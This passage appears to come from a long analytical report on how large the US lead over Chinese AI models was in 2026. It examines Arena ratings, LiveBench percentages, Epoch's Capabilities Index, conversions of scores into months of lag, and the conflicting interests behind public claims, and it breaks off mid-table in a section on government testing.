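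Fortune (2026) wrote that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value. That cannot be a single day's loss, because Nvidia was down 2.8% on Friday morning, and a 2.8% fall would equal $600 billion only if the company were worth more than $21 trillion. The figure may come from January 2025, when Nvidia lost $593 billion.

### Had China "erased" the lead?

On the day K3 was released, Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that the model "may rival" the best American systems, but warned that early benchmarks might overstate how well it did real work. Soon afterwards, Axios published the article announcing that America's lead was gone, based on the same Arena rankings, which placed K3 first in front-end coding and above Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking. Axios acknowledged in that article that parity might not last, since OpenAI and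 Anthropic were building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, which "could restore some distance at the frontier".

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, replied to the title with "No it didn't", though he thought K3 was impressive. Other commentators tried to estimate how far behind K3 was.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought a lag of six to nine months had shrunk to perhaps three to five. He called K3 "a true frontier model" and ranked Moonshot third among the world's developers, behind Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of Google and Meta. He was impressed that Moonshot had done this with far less money and computing power. He thought K3 should make people more willing to believe that China could take the lead soon, even if they still considered it unlikely.

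Zvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind, with six as his median. K3 was clearly weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, more than three months earlier. He also expected K3 to do somewhat worse in practice than on benchmarks. A preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index placed it about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models.

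Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, wrote that K3 was "roughly where I would expect on the curve rather than an unexpected leap", without giving a number for the gap. He predicted that people would treat it as another DeepSeek moment anyway. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had joined OpenAI, tried K3 on programming tasks and found it about equal to the best public models of the first quarter of 2026. That would imply a lag of three and a half to six and a half months, counting back from mid-July.

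| Commentator | Verdict on Kimi K3 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | America's lead is gone | Arena rankings |
| Nathan Lambert | 3 to 5 months behind | Several public rankings |
| scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind | Preliminary ECI score |
| Dean Ball | About 3.5 to 6.5 months behind | His own use for programming |
| Zvi | At least 4 months behind, median 6 | ECI, Mythos Preview, users' reports |
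| Ethan Mollick | On trend | Earlier Chinese progress |

The estimates in months are closer to each other than the arguments around them suggest, and a lag of about five months would be consistent with all of them. Only Axios's title is incompatible with the rest. Mollick was judging whether K3 was a surprise, so his verdict fits either a shorter or a longer lag.

Kimi K3 surprised some people. Fortune reported that Dario Amodei had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for at least another six months, and that Elon Musk had suggested early 2027. This is the best argument for treating K3 as more than the next step on a trend, because it shows that two heads of American AI companies had underestimated Moonshot. But K3 could beat their forecasts and still be months behind the best American models.

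Part of the disagreement may also come from comparing different stages of training. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that K3 was about eight months behind in pretraining, the first stage. Zvi thought Moonshot was closer in the later stages, partly because it had trained on the outputs of Claude, an accusation that White House officials also made. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that, a week after the release, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint test in which K3's cybersecurity skills were well below those of other frontier models.

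### From Qwen3.8-Max to December 2026

Alibaba made the next claim three days after K3's launch. It previewed Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and said the model was second only to Fable 5, which would make it better than GPT-5.6 Sol and K3. When Zvi wrote about the preview, he had not seen any reports from people who had tried the model.

The claim still affected coverage. Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", citing the new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The article disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper. K3 did come out weeks after Fable 5, but it had not matched Fable 5.

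In a headline on 15 September, the Associated Press wrote that China "closes the technology gap with the US". It also reported that K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index within two months, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released better models.

Chinese state media reported an even smaller gap in October. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence's latest figure of about 3%, published after the release of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told the paper that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and had since narrowed the gap to two or three months. That is shorter than most estimates for K3, and China Daily did not explain how he had reached it. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, considered Chinese models broadly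 comparable in basic capabilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use.

Gul observed in late November that much of the commentary was still about whether to measure the gap in weeks or months. But on 8 December, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2, whereas the gap in January had been 4 points.

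Artificial Analysis had changed its index during the year, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. K3's July score of 57 fell to 44 on a later version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 59 to 47, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. The newest version gives more weight to private questions and complex tasks, which Huxiu considers weak points of Chinese models. New releases had also widened the gap, raising the best American score by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1 in little more than a month.

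Chinese models were also no longer reliably cheaper. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08.

### Who gains from each verdict

Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China. In late 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "nanoseconds" behind America while criticising the ban on exporting Nvidia's best chips, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA CEO Warns U.S. Is ‘Nanoseconds Away’ From Losing The AI Race*. After K3, he told Axios that Chinese models were "excellent" and that American companies should be free to use them (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). Companies that run open-weight models also need chips. Zvi thinks that selling computing power to a country because it is catching up would be disastrous, and complains that people suggest it every time.

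Opponents of regulation used the claim to argue that rules would make America lose its lead. David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser on AI, has given different estimates of that lead but drawn the same conclusion. In June 2025 he thought Chinese models were three to six months behind and argued for fewer rules (PC Gamer, *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*). A year later he told Fox Business that America was "only six to nine months ahead", so every month counted (*Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). After K3 took first place on Arena, he wrote "This is how you lose the AI race" and blamed state regulations, blocked data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models, TNW reported.

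The Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026) cited K3 to argue against limits on open-weight models. Despite its headline, the article said only that China was "closing the gap quickly".

OpenAI and Anthropic can gain whether Chinese models are close behind or far behind. If the models are close, the companies have a stronger case for export controls and for restrictions on Chinese competitors, which Axios says both companies were seeking in Washington. If the models are far behind, customers have a reason to pay more for American ones. Lambert suspects that many people who shape the debate have an incentive to make open models look worse than they are, because good open models reduce the profits of closed labs.

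Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued that American laboratories would hardly lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious threat. That is probably true, but a cheaper model can take customers from a better one, so the lobbying is evidence of commercial competition but little evidence of parity.

American officials also had policies to defend. The Commerce Department maintained that the United States still led, which suited a government that had restricted chip sales to keep that lead. White House officials accused Moonshot of stealing capabilities from Anthropic's most powerful model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). If they were right, K3 would reflect less badly on the export controls. China Daily had the opposite interest, since a small gap suggests that the controls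 have failed and that Chinese industry is succeeding.

These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't show that any claim is false. Sacks wanted less regulation when he put the gap at six to nine months, but CAISI had estimated eight months after testing a Chinese model. Huang may sincerely admire Chinese models that are also good for his business. China Daily printed Yu's criticisms along with the flattering percentage.

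A company's interest in a claim matters most when nobody else can check the claim, as with Alibaba's ranking of a model that few people had used. A statement that goes against the company's interest can be more believable. Moonshot was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong within six months and would have benefited more than almost anyone if investors thought K3 equalled the best American models, but it told them that K3 did not.

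## Leaderboard ratings and the gap of a few per cent

In 2026, several widely quoted reports put the American lead at a few per cent. Stanford's AI Index gave 2.7% for March, and Bloomberg Intelligence gave 6% for June and 3% in October. Stanford compared ratings based on people's votes, while Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on a test, so the three figures don't form a series.

### From votes to a rating

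Anyone can vote on Arena. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models, which the site chooses and labels only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can ask follow-up questions before voting for one model, declaring a tie or marking both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, so voters cannot simply favour a company they like. Visitors can also compare models whose names they know, but Arena's *FAQ* states that those votes do not affect the rankings.

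A simple count of wins would overrate a model that had mostly met weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a strength rating and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. The ratings are chosen to fit all the votes as closely as possible. Arena originally updated its ratings after every vote, as chess sites do, but LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced that it was changing to Bradley–Terry because this made the ratings much more stable.

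If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected win rate is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If ties count as half a win for each side, two models with equal ratings each have a win rate of 50%, while a model with a 100-point lead has a win rate of 64% and one with a 400-point lead has 91%. In an older example from the blogger realcwl, Gemini was rated 1,299, 28 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which means users would have preferred Gemini 54% of the time.

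### Stanford's 2.7%

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index. The index's chapter on capabilities, *Technical Performance* (2026), gives the March ratings as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating.

Under the formula, the same 39 points give Claude an expected win rate of 55.6%, so voters would prefer it to Dola-Seed in about 56 of 100 comparisons.

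The win rate describes how people would vote, but the percentage gap means very little, because Arena ratings have no natural zero. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that only the differences between ratings matter. To set the level, the site fixed one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. If it had chosen 2,114 instead, every rating would be 1,000 points higher and the same votes would give a gap of 1.6%.

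| Change to every rating | Claude Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | Gap in points | Gap in per cent | Claude's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 39 | 8.4% | 56% |
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Add 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 39 | 1.6% | 56% |

Arena says it multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings, which it calls a "purely cosmetic transformation". The level of the ratings can also differ between Arena's own publications. An example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's ranking software, rates the ten leading models of mid-2025 between 1,061 and 1,124, while Stanford's ratings for the leading models of early 2025 are about 1,400.

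The choice of divisor can change the percentage slightly. Claude Opus 4.6 was 49 points ahead of GLM-5, the best open-weight model in March. Stanford HAI reports this gap as 3.3% in its highlights and 3.4% in the main text. Dividing by Claude's rating gives the first figure, and dividing by GLM-5's gives the second.

The ratings show that Chinese models have improved greatly since 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that in May of that year, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. A model with a 300-point lead wins about 85% of comparisons. By February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points behind o1, a gap at which each model wins about half the time.

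Most of the narrowing had happened before 2026. Between February 2025 and March 2026, the American lead grew from 5 points to 39, and the expected win rate rose from 51% to 56%. According to The Decoder, the previous year's AI Index had given a larger gap for February 2025, 23 points (1,385 to 1,362), but this was still smaller than the gap in March 2026. The two editions may differ because the newer one used ratings that Arena had adjusted for the style of answers.

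The 39-point lead was probably not due to chance. In LMArena's example, the margin of error is about 6 points either way for models with many votes and 16 points for one with fewer.

News reports sometimes mixed the percentage with other measures. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7%, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in 2023. The older figures were differences in benchmark scores, so subtracting 2.7% of an Arena rating from them does not show how much China had gained.

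### What voters can and cannot judge

Arena's votes are good evidence of what people like in everyday use. LMArena sorted the prompts it received in mid-2025 into overlapping categories. About 26% involved coding, 12% were creative writing, 7% were mathematics and 37% were classed as hard. Around 70% of votes were the first in their session, so most voters were not judging the result of a long collaboration.

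People also tend to like long, neatly formatted answers. When Arena first adjusted its ratings for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Stanford used adjusted ratings, so length and formatting should explain little of the gap in March 2026. The adjustment cannot correct for voters who prefer a confident answer because they do not notice it is wrong.

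A small overall lead on Arena can hide a large lead on the hardest prompts, because those prompts have little influence on the overall rating. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the site classes only 5.5% of prompts as expert-level, and that these separate the models more sharply. If one model won 80% of the votes against another on expert prompts and half of the votes on the rest, it would lead by 241 points on expert prompts but only 11 points overall.

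Long tasks are a problem too, because few visitors will spend hours checking a program before they vote. In June 2026 Arena opened a separate ranking for AI agents. It uses signs of success and failure in real work, such as whether users download the finished file or have to try again.

### Private testing before release

Companies can also improve their ratings by choosing carefully what to submit. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million Arena comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Arena had let a few companies test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before it released Llama 4.

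Testing several variants and keeping the best one raises ratings because some variants suit Arena's voters better and others are lucky. In a simulation, doing this with ten variants added about 100 points, more than twice the gap that Stanford reported between the two countries.

Developers can also train on Arena's data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models combined had received less than 30%. The researchers then trained a model on different mixtures of data. As the share from Arena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that improvement may not carry over to other kinds of work.

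Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena. Meta disputed accusations that it had used special variants of Llama 4 to improve its ranking.

However, this study is not a good reason to dismiss the Chinese results, because the practices it describes may have made the American lead look larger than it was. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, all American companies, benefited most from private testing. Arena also showed open-weight models less often and removed them more readily, which would have affected many Chinese models. The study ended before ByteDance released Dola-Seed-2.0, so it cannot show whether that model's rating was inflated.

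Arena has since changed some of its rules. Since September 2025, if a model was tested anonymously before release, Arena has labelled its rating "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. It also removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. But developers can still test several variants under codenames and choose which to release. Arena makes money by selling evaluations to model developers, including companies it ranks.

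### Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% and 3%

Bloomberg Intelligence took its October figure from LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and other tasks. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had scored 81.1, while Anthropic's best model had 83.4, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). The difference is 2.3 points:

2.3 / 83.4 = 2.8%

This figure rounds to the 3% that China Daily reported four days later as the lowest gap on record, but the same article quoted Stanford's 2.7% for March. Both claims can be true only because the percentages measure different things.

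A LiveBench score has a real zero, so this percentage is more meaningful than Stanford's. DeepSeek's model earned about 97% as many points as Anthropic's. But comparing the points lost is just as fair, and it makes the gap look larger. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points out of 100 and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost 14% more.

V4.1-Flash ranked sixth, the best position for a Chinese model since R1's breakthrough. The five models ahead of it all came from other countries and led it by at most 2.3 points. Only three of the top 15 were Chinese. Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote the report, considered DeepSeek comparable to the leading American systems but warned that such rankings keep changing.

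The 6% figure was for June, before Kimi K3 came out. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* linked the figure to two Chinese models' LiveBench rankings but did not give their scores. If Bloomberg Intelligence used the same calculation as in October, and the best American model scored around 80, the gap was about 5 points.

### Why gaps shrink near the top of a test

As models approach the maximum score on a test, a better model can lead by fewer points. Researchers call this saturation. A model that halves its errors can rise from 60 to 80 per cent on a hard test, but only from 98 to 99 per cent on an easy one.

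Stanford HAI gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which appeared to be 1% apart on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but 9% apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more answer choices. By early 2026, MMLU-Pro was also too easy. Its top 15 models all scored between 87% and just over 91%, and o1 was third, ahead of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released a year later. Because MMLU-Pro puts o1 above GPT-5.2, it is not much use for measuring how far behind a Chinese model is.

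Saturation can also make one country appear to be catching up when it is not. In the invented example below, both countries' best models halve their errors every six months, and the Chinese model reaches each score six months after the American one.

| Time | American score | Chinese score | Gap in points | Gap as share of American score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 60 | 20 | 25% | 6 months |
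| 6 months later | 90 | 80 | 10 | 11% | 6 months |
| 12 months later | 95 | 90 | 5 | 5% | 6 months |
| 18 months later | 97.5 | 95 | 2.5 | 3% | 6 months |

The gap falls from 25% to 3% while the lag stays the same. Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage fell from 15% to 3% during 2026. Real Chinese progress may well have caused part of this fall, but we cannot tell how much from the percentages. LiveBench's best score was well below 100, so the test was not completely saturated, though it hardly separated the top six models.

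On the Artificial Analysis index, which uses a harder set of tests, Claude Fable 5.2 led the best Chinese model by 18 points in early December, or 28% of Claude's score. This comparison also included newer models, so the choice of test accounts for only part of the difference from October's 3%.

### How much ordinary users would notice

For many everyday uses, people barely preferred the best American model in March 2026. Claude's 56% win rate would result if voters saw no difference in 88 of 100 comparisons, split those votes evenly, and preferred Claude in the other 12. It could also result if voters had strong but conflicting tastes.

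Kimi K3 leads Claude Fable 5 by 48 points in front-end coding, which corresponds to a win rate of 57%. This is almost the same as the American advantage that Stanford had described as "effectively closed".

A business that wants help with emails or short customer questions might reasonably choose the cheaper model when preferences are this close. Arena is much less useful for choosing a model to work for hours on a large program, so a business that needs one should test the models on that kind of work.

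## How a lag in months is calculated

Measuring a lag means finding the date when American models were as good as a Chinese model is now. A single benchmark rarely covers a long enough period, because models soon score close to its maximum. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around this problem, and several of the estimates for Kimi K3 in July 2026 relied on it.

### From many benchmarks to one scale

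The ECI uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. In its simplest form, a test-taker has an ability θ, a task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A test-taker whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The chance of success is 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. Arena's rating formula has the same form, but it compares two models instead of a model and a task.

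Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one. Model B scores 88% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one, and model C takes only the hard test and scores 73%. If we set the easy test's difficulty at 0, A's ability is 2. A scores 50% on the medium test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. By the same reasoning, B's ability and the hard test's difficulty are both 4, and C's ability is 5. C is three units better than A, although the two never take the same test.

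Real scores don't fit together this neatly, so a computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best predict all of them at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied this method to AI models. The researchers didn't use release dates or training compute to estimate ability, but the estimates still rose in a roughly straight line over time. This steady rise makes it more reasonable to convert points on the scale into months.

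### Epoch's version of the formula

Some benchmarks separate similar models more sharply than others, so Epoch adds a slope, α, for each benchmark:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

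| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better at telling apart two models that are both close to 145. WeirdML is less precise but useful over a wider range. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index includes 41 benchmarks.

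Epoch AI fixes the scale by arbitrarily setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. As with Arena ratings, only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a group that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

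### Three ways to turn scores into months

R1, from 20 January 2025, had an ECI of 139.3. That is between the scores of two American models, OpenAI's o1-mini from 12 September 2024 (136.6) and o1 from 17 December 2024 (142.7).

One can count the lag from the release of o1-mini, the last leading American model that was weaker than R1. That gives 130 days, or 4.3 months, which is probably too long because American companies had not yet reached R1's level when o1-mini came out in September. Counting from the release of o1, the first American model that was stronger than R1, gives 34 days, or 1.1 months. This is probably too short, because American companies may have passed R1's level some time before they released o1.

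The other option is to draw a trend line through the models that led the field and find when it reaches R1's score. Epoch AI's published line passes that score in November 2024, two to three months before R1 came out. scaling01 prefers drawing a second line through the Chinese models and measuring the distance between the two, because this also shows whether the lag is growing. He admits that trend lines can hide a sudden improvement and so might be unfair to Kimi K3.

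The table applies these methods to six models, each the best Chinese model on the ECI when it came out. The lags use Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026, by which time R1's score had risen slightly to 139.7.

| Model | Release | ECI | Months since last weaker American model | Months since first stronger American model | Months behind American trend line | Points behind best American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
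| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

The choice of method matters most for R1, because American companies had just made a large jump from o1-mini to o1. For Kimi K3, the three results are within a month of each other.

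Measured against the trend line, the Chinese lag grew from about two months for R1 to seven for Kimi K2.5, then fell to five for Kimi K3. Whether China appears to be catching up depends on the starting point, because the lag has shrunk since January 2026 but grown since R1.

Two newer Chinese models did not improve on K3. Qwen3.8-Max scored 156.4 and DeepSeek's August update of V4 Pro scored 155.2, which put them 5.8 and 8.0 months behind, counting from the last weaker American model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, almost 5 points more than Qwen3.8-Max, although Alibaba had described Qwen3.8-Max as second only to Claude Fable 5.

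### Epoch's average of seven months

Epoch AI measured the lag for every day since 2023, not only on release days. For each day, it took the best Chinese model available and looked for the American model it had matched, treating scores within 1 point as equal. The lag averaged seven months over the period up to December 2025.

A daily average is usually longer than the lag on release day, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. Kimi K3 was 5.3 months behind when it was released. No Chinese model had beaten it by 1 September, when the same calculation gave a lag of 6.8 months.

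The maximum lag of 14 months dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. When Epoch published the average, no Chinese model had surpassed o3, released in April 2025. On the September 2026 scores, Kimi K2.5 was the first to do so, more than nine months after o3's release.

Epoch says it counts the time since the leading American model was last no better than the Chinese one. Taken literally, this rule would give R1 a lag of about one month, because o1-mini was still the leading American model until o1 came out. But Epoch reports a minimum lag of four months, so it seems to have counted from o1-mini's release.

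As of September 2026, American companies had made all 13 models that had set a new record since the first reasoning models. OpenAI made ten, Google two and Anthropic one.

### Why an 8-point gap became four months

Epoch has also compared open-weight models with closed ones. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind, and Epoch AI converted this to a lag of four months. That looks too short, because the frontier had been advancing by 14 points a year:

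8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decided whether one model had caught up with another. It drew random samples of the benchmark scores, recalculated the index for each sample, and checked which model scored higher. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples, even if it lost in all the others.

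This is a standard test of whether the closed model is significantly better. But failing to show that one model is better does not show that the two are equal, and under this rule uncertain scores tend to shorten the lag. Epoch says the average would be six months if the open-weight model had to score higher. The remaining difference from 6.9 months is unsurprising, because the frontier advances in jumps rather than at a steady 14 points a year.

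The two averages were calculated under rules too different to show that China's lag fell from seven months to four, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Epoch's earlier study of open-weight models found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so by that measure the lag had grown slightly.

### The choice of index

scaling01 also calculated Kimi K3's lag using the Artificial Analysis index, and it was much shorter.

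| Method | Artificial Analysis index | ECI (preliminary score for K3) |
|---|---|---|
| From last weaker American model | 1.6 months | 5.3 months |
| From first stronger American model | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |
| Between the two trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Do the trend lines cross? | Yes, in late 2027 | No |

The lags of 1.6 and 1.2 months correspond to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which came out 49 and 37 days before K3. K3 and Opus 4.8 also have very close scores on the ECI, at 157.3 and 157.7. The indices differ mainly on older OpenAI models, such as GPT-5.4 Pro, which had already scored 158.6 on the ECI in March.

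scaling01 thinks the ECI is better for measuring general capability. Artificial Analysis chooses the weight of each test by hand, and by his count 58% of the weight goes to agent tasks and fairly short coding problems. The ECI's statistical model estimates how difficult and informative each benchmark is. He still considers the Artificial Analysis index a good guide to everyday usefulness, so its shorter lag may matter more to a company that wants help with ordinary programming.

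The result also depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes. It leaves out ratings based on votes because the formula works only with scores between 0 and 1, so K3's first place on Arena for front-end coding does not count. A single number can also hide large differences between subjects, so Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In its example, a model has an ECI of 160 in mathematics but 155 overall.

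### Uncertain and changing scores

K3's score of 157.3 has a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. Measured against the American trend line, the lower end is a lag of 7.3 months and the upper end a lag of 3.1 months. It is reasonable to say K3 was about five months behind, but the tenths of a month in the tables above are useful only for comparing methods.

Some models have much wider intervals. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship of September 2025, has an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, which is more than a year of progress at the frontier. Wide intervals are more likely when a model has few useful results. Epoch AI currently requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% is weak evidence of how good a model is. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified version of the index, in which a score of 50% on the hardest level of FrontierMath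 gives an estimated ECI of 161.6, plus or minus 0.75, and a score of 95% gives 176, plus or minus 4.

In 2026 Epoch changed how it calculates the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, argued that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. It produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. But it cannot handle scores of exactly 0 or 100%, so Epoch replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. In November, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reported that the choice of replacement values affects the results. On a logistic curve, 99.9% and 99.99% are as far apart as 50% and 91%, so a small change in the value that replaces a perfect score can matter. The September scores used here predate the new method.

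Scores can also change without a new release, because Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together whenever it adds data. Gemini 3 Pro led DeepSeek V3.2 by 9.4 points in the scores used for the seven-month average, but by September 2026 its lead was 6.6 points. That 2.8-point change equals more than two months of progress at the frontier's usual speed, so lags from old and new versions of the index are not comparable.

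Epoch's data include results for Chinese models run on outside services such as Fireworks, Chutes and Novita. A service might store a model's parameters less precisely or set it up badly, which could lower the model's score and make the Chinese lag look longer. This probably explains only a small part of the lag, because Epoch also has results from some Chinese developers' own services and ran some American open-weight models through outside services too.

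Other problems could make the lag look too short. Developers may report only their best results, although Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own tests and using independent rankings. There is also some evidence that developers of open-weight models train harder for public benchmarks. Epoch notes that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so the true gap may be larger. CAISI includes held-out benchmarks partly for this reason.

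### Does a month of lag mean more than it used to?

Before reasoning models, the frontier advanced by about 6 ECI points a year, so a lag of seven months meant a gap of 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same lag means a gap of about 8. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the leading model could once handle tasks 1.6 times as long as a model seven months behind it, and can now handle tasks about three times as long.

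China's lag in months can therefore shrink while the gap in capability grows. In late May 2024, around the time of the 14-month lag, GPT-4o was 4.2 points ahead of DeepSeek-V2 on the September 2026 scores. Kimi K3 was about five months behind when it came out, but Fable 5 was 5.2 points ahead of it. The lag had fallen by almost two thirds, while the gap in points had hardly changed, given the uncertainty.

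Months are still the better unit for a government racing to fix its software, because it needs to know how much time it has. But the usual lag measures how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now, while the government wants to know when a Chinese model will be as good as the best American model is today.

scaling01 calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. He estimated an ECI of 161 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. If Chinese models continued on their trend line, they would reach that score around 7 March 2027, a gap of 11 months. The trends of individual companies were steeper, and Moonshot's pointed to late December 2026, or 8.6 months. These are forecasts, and they depend on a converted score for Mythos as well as on Chinese progress continuing at the same speed. But they show how the best Chinese model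 could be five months behind by the usual measure while a government still had eight months or more before a Chinese model equalled Mythos.

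## Tests by US and British government institutes

American and British government institutes run the models themselves, sometimes on tests that developers have never seen, whereas Epoch AI builds its index partly from scores reported by other organisations. The institutes have usually found Chinese models further behind than the developers' own scores suggest.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. According to NIST, it replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, its job includes evaluating leading Chinese models. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it published the tests below as CAISI. UK AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023.

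### DeepSeek's 2025 models and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, published on 30 September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the May update of R1, and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

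In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Artificial Analysis had just ranked second, narrowly behind GPT-5. The table shows the percentages of tasks that it and four older models solved.

| Benchmark | Area | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
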